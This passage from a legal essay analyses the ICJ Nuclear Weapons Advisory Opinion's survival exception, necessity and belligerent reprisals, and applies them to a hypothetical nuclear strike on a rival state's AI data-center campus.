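He looked for the "smallest common denominator" between the two. He concluded that a state could use nuclear weapons only as a last resort, against an attack with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or one that otherwise threatened its existence. In support, he argued that no legal system may demand the suicide of one of its subjects, a principle he thought common to all legal systems. He also treated deterrence as legally relevant practice, because some states had based it on the right of self-defense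 and others had tolerated it. Judges Shi and Ferrari Bravo, who voted with him, denied that deterrence had this legal relevance.

Britain's attorney general told the Court that the law would become "an aggressor's charter" if an aggressor could deprive its victim of the only effective defense by hitting hard enough. This moral argument is a strong reason not to rule out nuclear weapons in advance, but it concerns only how much force a defender needs to stop an attack. Paragraph 42 of the Opinion also requires the defender to comply with the law of armed conflict, and it makes no exception for a state in danger of extinction.

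Fleischhauer's reasoning would also be hard to limit to nuclear weapons. If no law may require a state to commit suicide, a government about to be defeated could claim a right to use nerve gas or to kill prisoners when nothing else would save it. States have rejected both. German lawyers before the First World War defended a similar doctrine, that extreme military necessity overrides the laws of war. An American tribunal at Nuremberg dismissed it in the 1948 Krupp case, reasoning that the laws of war would mean nothing if each side could ignore them whenever it judged its situation critical.

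A survival exception would also reopen the argument over whose cause is just at the worst time. Koroma objected that the Court's answer let the states most likely to use nuclear weapons judge whether using them is legal. Weeramantry answered the point about suicide by writing that a rule permitting an act that could destroy the civilization the rule belongs to might suit a suicide club, but not a reasonable legal system.

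State A might instead plead necessity, a general excuse for a state that has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The main statement of this rule is in the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under these articles, necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot set it aside even by treaty. Bedjaoui had no doubt that the ban on indiscriminate weapons is such a norm, but the Court left the question open. According to the Commission's commentary, self-defense does not excuse violations of humanitarian law either.

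### A question left open, with the rules still in force

Bedjaoui thought the Court had merely declined to decide, and that the targeting rules continue to apply. He described a possible "head-on collision" between a state's survival and humanitarian law, but wrote that even extreme self-defense cannot release a state from rules the Court had called "intransgressible". His view matters because finding E would have failed without his vote, though it does not bind the six judges who voted with him.

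Higgins saw a problem with this reading, because a strike that complied with both the Charter and the law of armed conflict would plainly be lawful, and the Court could hardly have been unsure about that. She concluded that the uncertainty must concern strikes that violate the law of armed conflict. By refusing to rule them out, the Court had left open more than any nuclear power had asked for, since all those that appeared before it had accepted that they must comply with both bodies of law.

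The Court may have been unsure whether a nuclear strike in such an emergency could ever comply with the law, since it said it lacked the facts to decide. But it also cited "the current state of international law", which a shortage of facts does not explain.

No reading accounts for every phrase in finding E. Bedjaoui's fits the rest of the Opinion best, because it is consistent with paragraph 42, the unanimous finding D and the principle that a just cause does not relax the rules of war. Anyone who reads an exception for state survival into finding E has to infer it from a sentence in which the Court said it had reached no conclusion.

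Survival can still matter within the targeting rules. Higgins argued that massive civilian casualties could be proportionate only if no other method could eliminate the target and the military advantage concerned a state's survival or sparing its people vast and severe suffering. On her approach, an attacker must prove a threat to survival, as well as meet the other rules, before it may cause such harm. Schwebel's example also stays within the ordinary rules. He thought it might well be lawful to use a nuclear depth charge, far from any civilians, against a submarine that is about to fire nuclear missiles.

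### What governments and the Human Rights Committee have said since

Several nuclear powers have since described their policies in language close to the Court's. Britain says it would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defense, including the defense of its NATO allies. France used similar wording in its 2013 defense white paper. The American nuclear posture reviews of 2010, 2018 and 2022 also refer to extreme circumstances, but they speak of defending the "vital interests" of the United States and its allies and partners, which could include interests much less important than a state's survival.

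Russia has moved away from the Court's language. Its earlier doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the very existence of the state was in danger. Since November 2024, the doctrine has also allowed one if the attack poses a critical threat to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity.

None of these policies amounts to a legal claim that a state may disregard the targeting rules when its survival is at stake. At the 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the parties, including five nuclear powers, agreed by consensus that all states must comply with humanitarian law "at all times". That commitment makes it harder for a government to argue for an exception in extreme circumstances.

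The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, took a stricter position in 2018. Paragraph 66 of its General Comment No. 36, on the right to life in Article 6, states that threatening or using weapons of mass destruction, in particular nuclear weapons, is "incompatible with respect for the right to life" and may be an international crime. It describes these weapons as indiscriminate in effect and capable of destroying life on a catastrophic scale.

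The comment is especially relevant to the survival argument because of Article 4 of the Covenant. In that article, states agreed that a government may suspend some rights in an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but never the right to life.

However, the comment does not settle whether State A's strike is legal. The Committee's interpretations carry weight but do not bind states, and China has signed the Covenant without ratifying it. In 1996 the Court held that whether a killing in war is "arbitrary", and so violates the Covenant, depends on the law of armed conflict. A nuclear power could accept that approach and argue that the Committee's description does not fit a small explosion far from any town. The comment supports those who reject a survival exception, but they must still show that a particular strike would break the targeting rules.

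### Could a rival's lead in AI threaten a state's survival?

If there is an exception and Fleischhauer described it correctly, State A would need a right of self-defense, a threat to its existence, and no other way to stop that threat. On most views, self-defense requires at least an imminent armed attack. The Court did not define survival, but in ordinary usage a state survives if it continues to exist as an independent country, even if its government falls or it drops from first to fifth among the world's powers.

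**Conquest** is the clearest case. If B's army is overrunning A, and AI on the campus is directing the invasion, A's existence may be at stake. Fleischhauer described a similar case, an all-out attack that leaves surrender as the only alternative. But A would still have to show that destroying the campus would halt the invasion, and the strike might not halt it if B could run the same system elsewhere.

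**Loss of nuclear deterrence** is a harder case. B's AI might learn to track A's missile submarines or break into the computers that control A's warheads. A could then no longer be sure of retaliating, and its leaders might fear that B would soon dictate terms. That would be a serious strategic loss, but states can survive without nuclear weapons, as 184 of the 193 members of the United Nations do. Many of them rely on a nuclear-armed ally, but many others do not. A would be more exposed to attack, but it would not be under attack. Its claim would be much stronger if B began using the system to disarm it, since B would then be attacking A.

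**Economic decline** should not qualify, because any country in steep decline would then have an excuse to bomb its competitors. If B's companies take over world markets, A may lose jobs, tax revenue and eventually military power, and its government might collapse. But a state can cease to exist without an armed attack, as the Soviet Union did in 1991 with thousands of nuclear warheads and no invader, and the right of self-defense offers no remedy when that happens.

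**A danger to everyone**, such as B losing control of a system that could kill most of humanity, would clearly threaten A's survival as well as B's. A could even quote Shahabuddeen, who called the preservation of the human species the ultimate purpose of a legal system. It could argue that saving eight billion lives justifies 420 deaths near one campus.

Shahabuddeen and Bedjaoui were making the reverse point, though. They worried that a state trying to save itself with nuclear weapons might start an exchange that killed everyone, and Bedjaoui thought it foolhardy to put one state's survival above humanity's. A nuclear strike on a nuclear-armed rival carries that risk, so A would be accepting a known danger to humanity to reduce a disputed one. Finding E also concerns self-defense, and a system escaping its owner's control is not an attack by B. People who believe the danger from AI is real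 may find this unsatisfying, but the Opinion gives no single government the authority to act for humanity.

The speed of AI research makes some of these fears more reasonable than they were in 1996, or even a few years ago. AI systems now do a growing share of the leading companies' research, so a small lead could widen quickly and leave a rival less time to respond. But fast research is evidence only that B's models are improving, not that B's government intends to conquer anyone or that a better model would let it. This speed also weakens the case for a strike, because B or another country could soon rebuild what A had destroyed.

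Even if A faced conquest, its claim would probably fail because a nuclear strike would have to be a last resort. Small drones put data centers out of action for months in 2026. Unless B's air defenses were far better or the machines were deep underground, A could disable the campus with conventional weapons, and Fleischhauer's exception would not apply. He called the margin for lawful use "extremely narrow" even for a state facing annihilation.

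Nor could A create the emergency itself by bombing the campus first and then pleading survival against B's counterattack.

### What a belligerent reprisal requires

A belligerent reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that one side in a war commits to force the other to obey the law. Before modern war crimes courts, it was one of the few ways to enforce the rules. It was also easy to abuse, because the people it harmed had seldom committed the original violation.

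Under the customary rules, as the Red Cross and most military manuals describe them, a reprisal must respond to a serious violation of the law of armed conflict that the enemy has already committed. It may aim only to make the enemy comply with that law, not to punish or take revenge. The government must first try other measures, normally including a warning, and must make the decision at its highest level. The reprisal must be proportionate to the violation and must stop once the enemy complies.

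In paragraph 46 of the Opinion, the Court noted that some states had defended nuclear reprisals. It said that armed reprisals in peacetime are considered unlawful, but about wartime reprisals it said only that any right to them would be subject to proportionality, among other limits. Schwebel thought the word "any" cast unjustified doubt on an established right.

Schwebel used the Gulf War as an example. In January 1991, US Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, of American vengeance if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Baker later wrote that he had purposely left the impression that the response could be nuclear, although President George H. W. Bush had already decided that it would not be. Iraq had loaded biological agents into roughly 200 bombs and missile warheads the month before, but it never used them. Schwebel considered the threat lawful.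 If Iraq had used chemical or biological weapons, he thought a proportionate nuclear reprisal would also have been lawful, even if nuclear weapons were otherwise illegal, as long as no treaty ruled it out.

The evidence that the threat worked is weaker than Schwebel's argument suggests. It came mainly from Aziz, through the UN weapons inspector Rolf Ekeus, and Schwebel himself quoted Ekeus warning the US Senate to be cautious about a story that also helped Iraq explain its defeat. Even if the story is true, the example does not help a state that fears a rival's technology. For Schwebel, only the use of banned weapons in the war would have justified reprisal. He did not treat Iraq's secret effort to build nuclear weapons as grounds for it, even though that effort breached the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

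### The treaty bans and the British statement

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 prohibit reprisals against prisoners of war, the wounded, and civilians in enemy hands, but not against civilians living in the enemy's own cities. Additional Protocol I closed most of that gap in 1977 by banning reprisals against civilians in Article 51(6) and against civilian objects in Article 52(1). Later articles extend the ban to the natural environment, crops and water supplies, and nuclear power stations.

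The United Kingdom accepted these bans conditionally. When it joined the Protocol in 1998, it declared that it would consider itself entitled to take measures the Protocol prohibits if an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or civilian objects. It would do so only to make the enemy stop, after the enemy had ignored a formal warning and the highest level of government had made the decision. The measures would not be disproportionate and would end when the violations did.

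The United Kingdom and France can also defend nuclear reprisals by relying on their position that the Protocol's new rules do not cover nuclear weapons. Schwebel thought the negotiators had understood the restrictions on reprisals this way. If so, the restrictions would not apply to nuclear reprisals by China, North Korea or Russia either. Parties to the nuclear ban treaty cannot make this argument because they have given up nuclear use entirely.

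Customary law on reprisals against civilians is unsettled for states outside the Protocol. In the Kupreškić case in 2000, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that customary law prohibits them, relying heavily on the Martens Clause. The British military manual of 2004 called that reasoning unconvincing. The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law found a trend toward a ban but did not claim that one had fully formed. A state such as the United States or Israel can therefore still argue that it has a right of reprisal against enemy civilians, though few governments now say openly that they would use it.

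### Answering "in kind" in 2026

President Zelensky described the Yandex strike at Sasovo as a response to Russian attacks, which sounds like a claim of reprisal. The law does not recognize a general right to hit whatever the enemy has hit. A right of reprisal would matter only if Russia had seriously violated the law and Ukraine had then struck a civilian object. Ukraine needed no excuse for choosing the Sasovo site if it was serving Russia's army. Russia's earlier attacks were also not necessarily violations if the Ukrainian sites were really serving Ukraine's army, as Russia said.

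In that case Article 52 would forbid the response, because neither country joined the Protocol with a statement like Britain's. Even under the older customary rules, Ukraine would have had to act to make Russia stop its violation, and calling a strike a response doesn't show whether it was meant to do that or to take revenge. The harm would also have to be proportionate to the original violation. Choosing the same kind of target is not required and doesn't ensure proportionality, because two data centers of the same size can support very different numbers of patients.

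The exchange also shows why states restricted reprisals. Each government could present its latest attack as a response to the other's, and civilians in both countries lost services. With nuclear weapons, a second round of attacks could kill far more people than the violation that started the cycle.

### Why building AI gives no ground for reprisal

State A's first problem is that State B has not broken the law of armed conflict by training a model, because no rule in that law prohibits developing a powerful general-purpose AI system. If the two countries are at peace, State A cannot carry out a belligerent reprisal, and the Court described armed reprisals in peacetime as unlawful.

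A also could not excuse an unlawful strike by showing that B had broken some other law, for example by exceeding a treaty limit on training runs or by starting the war. Neither act violates the rules on how to fight, so neither would entitle A to break them.

A could cite one possible violation that involves the campus directly. B ran military jobs alongside the hospitals' records, and so may have failed in its duty to protect its own civilians from attack. Killing the civilians B endangered would be a perverse response to that failure. B could also deny that it committed a violation, let alone a serious one.

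The position changes if B uses AI to commit atrocities. Suppose its drones, guided from the campus, deliberately attack A's hospitals and kill 400 patients. B has seriously violated the law of armed conflict, and the halls guiding the drones are military objectives, which A may attack without claiming a reprisal. A would need to claim one only for an otherwise unlawful strike, such as the 100-kiloton one, which kills about 420 people and injures nearly 11,000. It would have to show that B had ignored a warning, that conventional strikes on the campus could not stop the attacks, and that injuring so many townspeople was a proportionate response. Even then, A could claim a reprisal only if it was not bound by the Protocol's bans.

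A reprisal must end when the enemy complies with the law, and B could comply by ending the attacks on hospitals while continuing to train the same model.
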